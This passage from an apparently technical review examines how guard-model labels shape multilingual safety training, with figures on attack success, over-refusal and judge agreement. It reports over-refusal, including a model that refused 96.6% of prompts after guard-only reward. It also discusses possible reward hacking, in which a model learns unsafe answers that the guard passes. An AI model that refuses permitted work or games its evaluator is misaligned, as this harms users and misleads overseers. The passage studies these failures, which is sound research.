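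The choice of rule also affects which faults remain. In a manual check of 1,200 RefusEU pairs, every chosen answer was a safe and valid refusal. All the faults were in the rejected answers, where a flag from one guard was enough to keep a harmless reply. These pairs are probably less harmful than pairs of two refusals, because a harmless reply that goes along with the request still differs clearly from a refusal. But they teach the model little about what a dangerous answer looks like, and they made up almost half of the sample in the worst-affected language.

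## Does the trained model inherit the labeller's gaps?

A faulty preference pair only matters if training on it changes what the model does. To measure this directly, a researcher could have a guard and native speakers label the same set of answers, train a copy of the model on each set of labels, and compare the copies in each language. None of the studies cited here reports an experiment that changes only the labeller, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from a model trained with a guard as its only source of reward, experiments with deliberately reversed labels, and models trained on automatically labelled pairs in many languages.

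### A guard as the only teacher

Qwen used the four-billion-parameter version of its guard to train Qwen3-4B, a general model of the same size, by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's high-reward answers more likely. An answer received a reward of 1 if the guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it "safe", and 0 otherwise, so a "controversial" label counted as a failure. In DPO the builder fixes the pairs before training, but here the guard labelled new answers throughout training. The model could therefore learn by trial and error which answers the guard labels "safe".

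All the training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, an English collection that includes both plain and disguised requests. Qwen kept only the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers from the untrained model in eight attempts.

Qwen also trained a second version with a reward that included helpfulness:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, w) & \text{if the guard finds the answer or reasoning unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, w) & \text{if the guard finds a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

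Here $w$ is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. An unsafe answer receives at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, so the model scores highest when it gives a helpful answer that the guard classifies as neither unsafe nor a refusal.

Two other models judged the results. These are the figures for answers without a reasoning step:

| | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
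|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard as the only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard plus helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When the guard was the only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything, with a refusal rate of 96.6%. Many of these refusals were appropriate, because the test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. But if the rate covers the whole test, the model refused about 2,135 prompts. Since only 2,000 were harmful, it must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

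This is the clearest case of a model learning exactly what a guard measures. The guard correctly labelled refusals as safe, but the reward had no term for usefulness. A set of preference pairs has the same gap if every chosen answer is a refusal, as in RefusEU.

The second version may also show a model learning a guard's mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-235B flagged 52.5% of the answers as unsafe and WildGuard flagged 35.3%, so WildGuard flagged at most about two thirds of the answers that Qwen3-235B did. After training, the figures fell to 13.5% and 1.9%, so WildGuard flagged at most about 14% of them.

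We would expect this if the model had learned to write unsafe answers that Qwen3Guard passes, and if WildGuard has similar gaps. A more innocent explanation is that the reward discourages refusals, which may lead the model to give careful, partial answers to harmful questions, and judges with different standards disagree most about answers like these. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, and they include no breakdown by language.

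### What reversed labels do

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small English model without safety training, on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset with safety preferences. Before training, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs. Two guards, MD-Judge and the Nemotron guard from CultureGuard, then judged the trained model's answers to the test prompts:

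| Pairs reversed | Attack success, MD-Judge | Attack success, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| 0% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 66.3% | 23.9% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 25.2% |

A simple calculation predicts roughly this pattern. At the start of training, each reversed pair cancels the effect of one correct pair, so if a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is reversed, the average push towards safer answers shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its full strength. This gives 80%, 60% and 40% when 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs are reversed. By MD-Judge's count, the model kept 77%, 43% and 26% of the improvement it had made with the original labels, so the losses at the two higher levels were somewhat larger than predicted. By the Nemotron guard's count, there was no loss at 10%, but the loss at 30% was similar to MD-Judge's.

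Even with 30% of the labels reversed, both judges rated the trained model slightly safer than the untrained one. When errors are random, training still moves the model in the direction of the correct majority. In the earlier Hindi illustration, fewer than 3% of the pairs were reversed, so random reversals at that rate should reduce the improvement by only about 5%. But a guard's errors tend to cluster in particular topics, such as drug slang, and an experiment with random reversals can't show what a model would learn about those topics.

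The training method affected the attack success rate more than reversing labels did. Dr. DPO, the variant introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, had a rate of 17.0% with the original labels and 32.0% when 30% of them were reversed, according to MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues' own method, CompassDPO, limits the influence of pairs with very high losses and partly reverses a few that conflict strongly with what the model has learned so far. Its rate went from 13.0% to 22.1%. Both methods did better with 30% of the labels reversed than ordinary DPO did with none reversed.

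With label smoothing and 30% of the labels reversed, the attack success rate was 71.3%, slightly worse than with ordinary DPO. These results all come from one small model, though, and Liu and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

### Pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe

The labels that Liu and colleagues started from also had problems. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) relabelled 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with GPT-4o-mini, which classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. The dataset's label records which of two answers is safer, so when both are harmful, the less harmful one is still the chosen answer.

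Kumar, Smith and Yadav call these labels "effectively inverted", which seems too strong. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO with the original labels lowered the attack success rate of all four models tested, whereas truly inverted labels would have made the models less safe. Measured by MD-Judge, the rate fell from 67.5% to 26.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 32.2% to 20.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a pair of harmful answers can still be useful for training if the chosen one really is less harmful.

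By contrast, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 32.2% to 70.6% as measured by MD-Judge, and from 13.2% to 52.9% as measured by the Nemotron guard. If the examples were the chosen answers, as is usual for this baseline, the model was mostly imitating harmful text. The extra term in MSafeTemp's DPO loss carries a similar risk, because it also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer.

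These results are only partly reassuring for someone who labels pairs with a guard. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the two answers were compared directly and the safer one was ranked first. But when a guard mistakenly passes one of two harmful answers, it may pass the more harmful one.

The team found a different problem in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of its rejected answers safe, because the labels often recorded which answer was more helpful. The team combined the two datasets and kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This cleaning replaced the original labellers' judgement with GPT-4o-mini's. All the training runs used the cleaned pairs, so they don't show how much the cleaning helped.

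### RefusEU's results by language

We need results for each language to find out whether a guard's weakness in a language carries over to the trained model. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each on four language mixtures from RefusEU, including a balanced mixture of all 12 languages and an English-only set. The starting models had already had their refusals removed and answered 59% and 68% of the test prompts unsafely.

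The table gives attack success rates on 1,400 test prompts per language. The "original 8B" column is for Meta's instruction-tuned model, which has its refusals intact and was not trained on RefusEU.

| Language | Guards that list it | Original 8B | 8B, balanced | 8B, English only | 70B, balanced | 70B, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource languages | Both | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
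| Polish | PolyGuard-Qwen | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Czech | PolyGuard-Qwen | 13.0% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Slovak | Neither | 12.2% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | Neither | 33.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 19.8% |
| Lithuanian | Neither | 15.4% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Latvian | Neither | 34.6% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

The balanced 8B model averages 6.7% in the four languages that neither guard lists and 1.1% in the six that both list, which at first sight suggests that it inherited the guards' gaps.

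But the 70B model trained on the same labelled pairs stays below 1.5% in all four of those languages. If bad labels were the sole cause of the 8B model's failures in Slovak and Latvian, the larger model should fail similarly. The original 8B model, which was not trained on RefusEU's labels, was also weak in these languages, with an attack success rate of about 34% in both Slovenian and Latvian. The original 70B model's rates were 7.4% and 5.6%. This suggests that the smaller model's poor command of the languages is a large part of the problem. On ordinary requests in Latvian, the balanced 8B model scored 1.0 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, while the balanced 70B model scored 2.6.

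The failures also don't closely follow the guards' language coverage. Neither guard lists Slovenian, but the balanced 8B model has a lower failure rate in Slovenian than in Polish, where PolyGuard-Qwen did well in a test with human labels.

The manual check of RefusEU's rejected answers can also be compared with the attack success rates of 8B models that the team trained on one language each. If poor labels led directly to an unsafe model, the languages with the fewest dangerous rejected answers should have the highest attack success rates. Across all 12 languages, the correlation between the two is only about −0.24, and Latvian accounts for most of it. French and Latvian both had 63 dangerous answers out of 100, but the French model had an attack success rate of 1.1% in French, while the Latvian model had 8.1% in Latvian. Slovak had 89 dangerous answers, and its model had a rate of 5.0%.

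The labels may still have contributed to the 8B model's failures. A large model could learn from the other 11 languages how to treat a harmful request, and so be unaffected by some bad Slovak pairs that would mislead a smaller one. In that case, the failures would come from both bad labels and weak Slovak. The check of the rejected answers relied on one reviewer who read machine translations, so its figures for each language are rough.

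The 70B results do show that pairs in an unlisted language can be useful. Before training, this model answered 73% of the Slovenian prompts unsafely. Training on English pairs alone lowered the rate to 19.8%, and the balanced mixture lowered it to 1.5%. The balanced set had 12 times as many pairs as the English set, but the set of six high-resource languages, with half as many pairs as the balanced one, lowered the rate only to 11.1%. Slovenian pairs, or pairs in related languages, therefore seem to account for much of the further reduction.

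### The balanced 8B model and replies in other languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mixture gave the lowest attack success rates for both model sizes. Their table supports this for the 70B model, with an average of 0.5%. But for the 8B model, the balanced mixture had the highest average of the four, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for training on English alone and 2.1% for training on everything except English.

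Adding Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian pairs seems to have made the 8B model less safe in those languages than training on English pairs alone. Faulty labels could explain this, but so could the language of the replies. The model trained only on English pairs often didn't reply in the user's language, presumably using English instead. Only 23% of its replies to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, compared with 63% for the balanced model. For Lithuanian, the figures were 58% and 89%. A small model that refuses well in English may be safer when it switches to English, though it is less useful to someone who reads only Slovak.

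Language switching does not explain all of the difference between the two models. In Polish, they replied in the right language about equally often (76% and 80%), yet the balanced model's attack success rate was nearly three times as high. Labelling errors are also a less likely explanation in Polish than in some other languages, since the reviewer found 96 of 100 rejected answers dangerous. The team reports a single training run for each mixture, so some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

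The 70B models replied in the user's language almost every time, whichever mixture the team used, so language switching has little effect on their results. This makes them the more informative models for comparing labels across languages.

### MSafeTemp before and after DPO

Neuwinger and colleagues tested their models before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO on the pairs that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled. The test used harmful and benign prompts derived from HarmBench in 60 languages, with these results for three of the models:

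| Model and stage | Attack success, all languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 82.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| After DPO | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 34.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
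| After DPO | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| After DPO | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 24.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall in attack success. DPO's clearest effect is to lower over-refusal across all languages for all three models. This fits the preference data, since most of the pairs for Apertus taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. As in Qwen's experiment, the models mainly learned what most of the feedback rewarded.

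Olmo's over-refusal stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 2.7% to 28.4% on average across all languages. The rise came during fine-tuning, before the model saw any preference pairs, so the preference labels can't have caused it. DPO then reduced over-refusal. GPT-OSS-120B had also verified the benign answers used for fine-tuning, so its mistakes could have entered at that stage. But Apertus, trained on the same mixture of data, rose only from 10.3% to 13.4%. As with RefusEU, similar data had very different effects on different models.

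The training also worked in languages without any training data. Sixteen of the 60 test languages, including Hausa, Nepali, Urdu and Welsh, do not appear in the training set. After training, their average attack success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the other languages. Much of what a model learns about refusing therefore seems to carry over between languages. A few bad labels in Thai would probably do limited damage if the labels in other languages were good, because the model also learns how to behave in Thai from those other labels. But a labelling mistake repeated in every training language could carry over too, and affect Welsh users even though the dataset contains no Welsh.

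Llama refused 4.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench before training and 24.8% after DPO. OR-Bench is an English set of prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless, and it did not come from the team's pipeline. On MSafeTemp's English benign prompts, Llama's over-refusal fell slightly. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of the new refusals may be correct. But testing Llama only on benign prompts from the pipeline that produced its training data would not have shown the increase.

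### When the labeller also grades the test

All of these results depend on how well the judge recognises unsafe answers. If the judge misses the same kinds of unsafe answers as the labeller, the trained model can inherit those gaps with no effect on its score.

RefusEU is the clearest example because the two guards that filtered its pairs also judged the trained models, with GPT-4o-mini deciding when they disagreed. A pair was kept only if at least one guard flagged the rejected response. If neither guard recognises a Latvian slang word for a drug, a compliant answer that uses it will not appear in training as a rejected response. If the trained model gives such an answer in the test, both guards will pass it, so it will not go to GPT-4o-mini.

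The team split one filtered collection of pairs into training and test sets, so both guards had recognised every test question as harmful. If either guard fails to recognise a kind of harmful question, that kind is missing from both sets, and the test can't show how the model handles it.

The comparison between the 8B and 70B models shows that the failures the guards can detect do not come from the labels alone. It does not rule out a blind spot that both models inherited, because both would still get good scores.

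Errors in judging can also create or hide differences between languages. If $u$ is the true share of unsafe answers, and the judges together have a miss rate $m$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the test reports

$$\text{measured rate} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

Suppose a model answers 10% of prompts unsafely in both German and Latvian, and the judges never flag a safe answer. If they miss 10% of the unsafe answers in German and 40% in Latvian, the measured unsafe rates are 9% and 6%, and the model looks safer in Latvian. False alarms raise the measured rate. If the judges wrongly flag 1.5% of safe answers, a model that never answers unsafely still scores 1.5%, the same as the 70B model's result in Slovenian. Differences between rates this low therefore mean very little.

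To avoid this problem, Qwen did not use Qwen3Guard to judge the models trained with it. But the judges it used were not fully independent of the guard, because a version of Qwen3-235B had helped label the guard's training data. The Qwen3-235B judge still found far more unsafe answers than WildGuard did, so this overlap clearly did not hide all of them. It could have hidden some that both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3Guard classify as safe.

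MSafeTemp's labeller, GPT-OSS-120B, and its judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, are closely related. To check whether this affected the results, Neuwinger and colleagues had models from another family rejudge 5,000 of the answers. These came from Apertus and Llama before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. Llama Guard 4 and Llama-3.3-70B both judged the answers to harmful prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B also judged those to benign prompts.

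Both outside judges confirmed the main finding, that the two models gave fewer unsafe answers after the full training than before it. The estimated fall was 8.4 to 13.7 percentage points according to the original judge and 6.5 to 17.0 according to the outside judges. An outside judge also confirmed the direction of every change in over-refusal. However, most of the over-refusal added by fine-tuning disappeared when the team counted only complete refusals, which means many of the added over-refusals were hedged or partly helpful answers.

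The effect of DPO alone, the stage that used the labelled pairs, is less certain. For Llama on the WildGuard prompts, DPO raised attack success by 0.1 percentage points when scored by the original judge, 2.1 points when scored by Llama-3.3-70B, and 7.3 points when scored by Llama Guard 4. The difference between judges could mean that the model learned to give unsafe answers that GPT-OSS models tend to pass, but it could easily be noise. Each combination of model, stage and test has only about 200 answers to harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4's scores show a small decrease for the same model on HarmBench.

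The original judge was also stricter overall. It flagged partly compliant answers, and answers with both harmless and harmful uses, that the other judges accepted. This strictness makes it less likely that the judge missed the faults of a related labeller.

The judges agreed less about harm in low-resource languages than in English. Cohen's kappa between the original judge and Llama Guard 4 was 0.53 in English, 0.40 in high-resource languages and 0.31 in low-resource ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.59 in English and 0.42 in low-resource languages. Agreement about refusals remained high, at 0.89 and 0.84, probably because a refusal is easier to recognise than a harmful answer.

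Either judge's mistakes could explain the lower agreement. Llama Guard 4 did much worse in Arabic than in English in Qwen's tests, so it may have made most of the mistakes. Still, if two judges disagree about whether a Yoruba answer is harmful, only someone who reads Yoruba can tell which is right.

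## How can guard labels be checked and improved?

Someone who reads Yoruba can settle a disagreement between two judges, but few teams can pay that person to read every answer in a large dataset. Most teams have to ask the reader to check a sample, check the labels with other models, or choose a training method that needs fewer labels in Yoruba.

### Reading a sample of the pairs

For RefusEU, one researcher read English machine translations of 100 random pairs from each of the 12 languages and answered seven questions about each pair with "yes", "no" or "unsure". All 1,200 chosen answers were safe and real refusals.

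A sample without errors doesn't prove that there are none in the rest. If a share $q$ of the chosen answers is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, the 1,200 answers rule out an overall error rate above 0.25%, but the 100 answers in each language only rule out a rate above 3% for that language. RefusEU has 34,668 training pairs, 2,889 in each language, so both limits come to about 87 pairs. The dataset could therefore contain about 87 harmful chosen answers, all in a single language such as Latvian.

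Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that the safety labels are absolutely reliable. That is fair for the chosen answers, though these were also the easy half. A model had instructions to refuse, and neither guard had flagged the result. The rejected answers were less reliable:

| Language | Rejected answers that address the question (of 100) | Rejected answers that are dangerous (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
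| Polish | 100 | 96 |
| English | 99 | 93 |
| Italian | 96 | 75 |
| Lithuanian | 95 | 74 |
| French | 89 | 63 |
| Latvian | 87 | 63 |
| German | 72 | 57 |

Across all 12 languages, the reviewer judged 974 of the 1,200 rejected answers dangerous. At least 157 of the others still addressed the question. For example, one Italian answer treats a question about armed robbery as a role-playing game and offers general tips. With 100 answers per language, the true share of dangerous answers in German could be from about 47% to 67%, still far below the English share. Both guards list German as a supported language, so poor coverage isn't an obvious cause.

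The audit covered only finished pairs. It can't show how many good refusals the guards wrongly flagged, or which harmful questions they failed to recognise, because the pipeline had already discarded those. The reviewer read machine translations into English, which can hide clumsy Latvian or lose a euphemism that a Latvian speaker would notice. The audit also had only one reviewer, so it can't show how often a second would have disagreed.

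### How often people agree with a guard

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3's labels with human labels. Ten language models answered 1,000 random prompts from Egida, the English dataset of jailbreaks. Five members of the team then labelled the answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three people labelling each answer. With "uncertain" labels excluded, the guard agreed with the raters 77.7% of the time on average, ranging from 74.2% with the oldest rater to 81.0% with one of the youngest. Agreement among the raters was 75.5%.

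The team takes this as evidence that the guard is reliable, since it agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the two figures may measure different things. The second, 75.5%, is the agreement rate between the three raters of each answer. If it counts only the answers on which all three agreed, two of the three still agreed on each of the other 24.5%. Two raters would then have agreed $75.5 + 24.5/3 = 83.7\%$ of the time on average, more often than they agreed with the guard.

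Dropping the "uncertain" labels also makes the task easier. The raters used that label when they doubted that a question had any harmful intent, as with "Why should guns be banned entirely?", and a guard has to label answers to such questions too. The agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so a builder can't use it to estimate how many pairs will be wrong. And since everything was in English, the rate is weak evidence of how well the same guard would do in Slovak.

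The study suggests a rough limit on how closely a good guard can match human labels. If careful people disagree on a fifth or a quarter of the answers to jailbreak prompts, no guard can match all of them, and a team that checks a guard against one person's labels will partly be measuring how well the guard matches that person's opinions.

### Agreement between guards

Comparing two guards costs almost nothing, but the result is easy to misread. In RefusEU, the guards matched on more than 90% of the questions and still showed clear discrepancies, because nearly all the questions were unsafe. Suppose two guards label 1,000 such questions:

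| | Guard B: unsafe | Guard B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A: unsafe | 910 | 40 |
| Guard A: safe | 40 | 10 |

The labels match on 92% of the questions and would match on 90.5% by chance. With these two figures as $p_o$ and $p_e$, Cohen's kappa is:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.920 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.16$$

The kappa is very low, at 0.16, because the two guards agreed on only 10 of the 90 questions that at least one of them labelled safe. A team that wanted to remove harmless questions would remove very different ones depending on which guard it used.

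Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of questions that are unsafe. In the pilot for RefusEU, 97% of Mistral's Polish questions were unsafe, compared with 71% of its Slovenian ones. If two guards each mislabelled 10% of safe questions and 10% of unsafe ones in both languages, and their errors were independent, their kappa would be 0.17 in Polish and 0.59 in Slovenian, even though they were equally accurate in both.

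This could explain why agreement on RefusEU's questions was more stable in Lithuanian, Latvian and Slovak. If the question-writing model produced more harmless questions in those languages, as it did in Slovenian, kappa would be higher there even without more accurate guards. The comparison also covered only the questions, but the order of a preference pair depends on the labels of the answers.

High agreement on answers would not show that the labels are correct either, since guards with the same teachers can share mistakes, and an agreement score counts those as agreement. Checking a sample of the answers that both guards passed gives an estimate of how many unsafe ones they both missed. Suppose two guards label 10,000 answers and both pass 6,500 of them. If a native speaker reads 100 of these and finds six unsafe, the dataset probably contains about 390 shared misses, and plausibly anywhere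 from 180 to 810.

### Translating answers into English before labelling

Guards tend to do best in English, so a builder could machine-translate each answer and label the translation. This helps only if the translation keeps the harm visible. Let $t$ be the share of unsafe answers that look harmless after translation, and $m_E$ the guard's miss rate in English. The combined miss rate is then

$$t + (1-t)\,m_E$$

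Translation lowers the miss rate only if this is less than $m_L$, the guard's miss rate in the original language, which means

$$t < \frac{m_L - m_E}{1 - m_E}$$

The miss rates that Lenin and colleagues report for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly put the limit at 18% in Hindi, 8% in Thai, 3% in Arabic and only about 1% for the ten European languages other than English. A mediocre translation system could therefore help in Hindi, but even a good one might make the labels worse in Czech or Dutch.

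This fits the result of *PL-Guard*, which translated its Polish test set into English and found that Llama Guard 3's score dropped by about five points. There is no equivalent test for a language that guards handle badly, where translation should help most.

RefusEU includes a related experiment on writing answers rather than labelling them. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a translation model, EuroLLM-9B, to translate everyday writing tasks into English and the models' replies back. In the less well-resourced languages, this gave better text from the 8B models than having them reply directly. For the 70B models it brought little benefit. Translation seems to help when the model is weak in the language, and the same is probably true of guards.

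A builder could also run the guard on both versions and send an answer to a native speaker only when the labels differ. This would catch some softened translations and some of the guard's failures in the original language. It would miss harm that depends on local knowledge the guard lacks even in English, such as the name of a regional extremist group.

### Setting a threshold for each language

Most guards can output a score as well as a verdict, and the usual cut-off may suit English better than Thai. A team with some labelled Thai answers could use them to choose a different cut-off. None of the studies cited here tests this for response labels, though a few results suggest when it would work.

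A guard is easiest to fix when it ranks answers correctly but gives them all lower scores in one language. Llama Guard 3 came close to this on prompts about local subjects in Southeast Asia, where a lower threshold would have caught many of the harmful prompts it missed, with few extra false alarms.

Hindi looks like a harder case. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly flags an answer in any language when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. It produces more false positives and more false negatives in Hindi than in English, so moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

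Lenin and colleagues argue against tuning thresholds to each benchmark, because the distribution a text comes from is unknown when a guard is in use. Such tuning inflated the average F1 by about three points in their measurements. The objection is weaker for tuning by language, since a builder nearly always knows which language an answer is in, but the threshold could still overfit the sample. The team checked for this by choosing its English rule on half of the test data and scoring it on the other half, and the average F1 fell only from 83.6% to 83.3%. They had 12,347 labelled responses, and the drop would probably be larger with only 200 in Latvian.

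For preference pairs, two thresholds may work better than one. A builder could accept an answer as chosen only if its score is very low, accept one as rejected only if its score is very high, and drop everything in between. Similarly, Lenin and colleagues excluded responses from their training data when two judges disagreed on them. Like requiring two guards to agree, using two thresholds leaves fewer pairs.

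### Using a policy-reading guard or a general model as a second judge

A second judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Guards that read a written policy are good candidates, because they depend less on one company's fixed categories. Lenin and colleagues collected published F1 scores for several of them on the English WildGuardTest and on PolyGuardPrompts:

| Guard | Reads a written policy | English | Average of 17 languages |
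|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Yes | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Shieldstral, 3B | Yes | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | No | 78.9% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety, 4B | Yes | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | No | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| WildGuard, 7B | No | 75.4% | 65.3% |

The scores come from different teams, so small gaps between them mean little. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard scores almost as well outside English as in English. Reading a policy doesn't seem to be the reason, since Qwen3Guard doesn't read one and its average drops just as little. These averages could hide a bad result in one language, and none of the 17 languages is African. In UbuntuGuard's ten African languages, gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than in English.

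General language models can also act as judges, though the most detailed recent comparison by language is not about safety. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compares GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, which outputs probabilities for a judgement instead of writing text. In one test, the models judged whether given answers to exam questions in 23 languages were correct. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen 85.7%. Jev's agreement with its English verdicts fell to 77.5% in Yoruba but was 96.8% in Albanian, another low-resource language.

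The direction of the errors matters more for preference data. In the low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's judgements were wrong where its English judgements had been right, mostly because it accepted incorrect answers that it had rejected in English. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. If judges behave similarly on safety, which nobody has shown, a model like Jev would pass more unsafe answers in Yoruba than in English, while a model like Qwen would flag more safe answers as unsafe. These two kinds of judge might then complement each other better than two judges that both err towards acceptance.

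Liu and colleagues also found that the judges did about as well with English instructions as with instructions in the language of the text, and slightly better on the exam questions. This agrees with the results from UbuntuGuard. When a judge compares two answers directly, a builder should show it the answers in both orders. Qwen picked the same answer both times in only 76.6% of cases, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6.1.

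Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-6.1 cost $0.82 to $5.01 per 1,000 judgements, so it could label 100,000 answers for at most about $500, compared with about $30,000 for one human annotator. Jev was at least 31 times cheaper than GPT-6.1, and the team suggests sending only Jev's least confident judgements to a stronger model. In their tests, this brought only modest gains on most tasks, because a judge can be confident and wrong.

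### Training without labels in the new language

Some methods try to avoid the problem by transferring a model's English behaviour to other languages. They need translations, but no guard has to label answers in languages such as Bengali or Swahili during training.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from a measurement they call the reward gap. For a prompt with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, it is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token:

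$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and the attack success rates on the same 100 questions were 9% and 57%. MPO trains the model to make the gap in each other language match the English one:

$$\text{loss} = \big( \beta\, \text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}} \big)^2$$

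A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the English gap, and another term keeps the model's internal representations of the English prompts close to the originals. The training data were 100 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and their machine translations into six languages. The average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% after ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

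If a labeller swaps the safe and unsafe answers, this term of the formula is unaffected, because both gaps change sign and the squared difference stays the same. The direction of training depends on which answer the model already prefers in English. If it prefers the harmful answer in English, MPO will train the model to prefer it in Bengali too, even when the label is right. The choice of source language matters a great deal for the same reason. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Bengali one, the attack success rate rose to 58.2%, well above that of the untrained model.

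Other teams have had less success with MPO. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, MPO reduced the rate for LLaMA-3-8B from 21.2% to 11.8%, but DPO reduced it to 8.4%. For Qwen-3-8B, MPO did better than DPO, with 12.4% against 19.5%. The paper also proposes its own method, which needs no written answers. Two copies of the same model receive a harmful question in, for example, Bengali. One copy, the teacher, also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The other copy, the student, gets only the Bengali question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Training gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tend to be the words that begin a refusal.

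With this method, the average rate for LLaMA-3-8B on MultiJail fell to 2.0%. In Swahili it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training questions were only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Both parts of the teacher's extra information were necessary, since the average was 7.0% with only the English question and 8.0% with only the instruction. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead gave an average of 11.6% and cut the model's score on a multilingual exam of general knowledge from 48% to 19%.

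According to the study, the method requires a model that is already safe in English and good translations of the questions. It also can't teach a model a new language, and Qwen-3-8B's answers in Swahili remained mostly incoherent.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, keep the preference pairs but need the answers in only one language. They add a term to DPO that pushes the model to represent a prompt and its translations in the same way. For each prompt, they take the model's internal vector at the last token in each language, pass it through a linear layer, scale it to length one, and put the vectors side by side in a matrix. The loss depends on the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, in order of size, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions:

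$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss favours the largest value. With ten languages, if all the vectors point the same way, $\sigma_1$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and the other singular values are zero. If the vectors are all at right angles to each other, every singular value is 1. Training therefore moves the vectors for the ten versions of the prompt towards a single line, so that what the model learns from the pairs in one language also applies to the others.

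For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average share of safe answers across ten languages was 59.6% before training, 66.4% after DPO alone and 95.9% after DPO with the extra term. In Kurdish, the share was 17.2% after DPO alone and 97.2% with the extra term. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so these figures may be somewhat inflated. In the same comparison, MPO raised Qwen's average only to 65.5% and lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 81.8% to 79.0%.

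| Method | What the new language must supply | What it takes from English |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | Translations of the prompts and both answers | The original pairs, and how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other |
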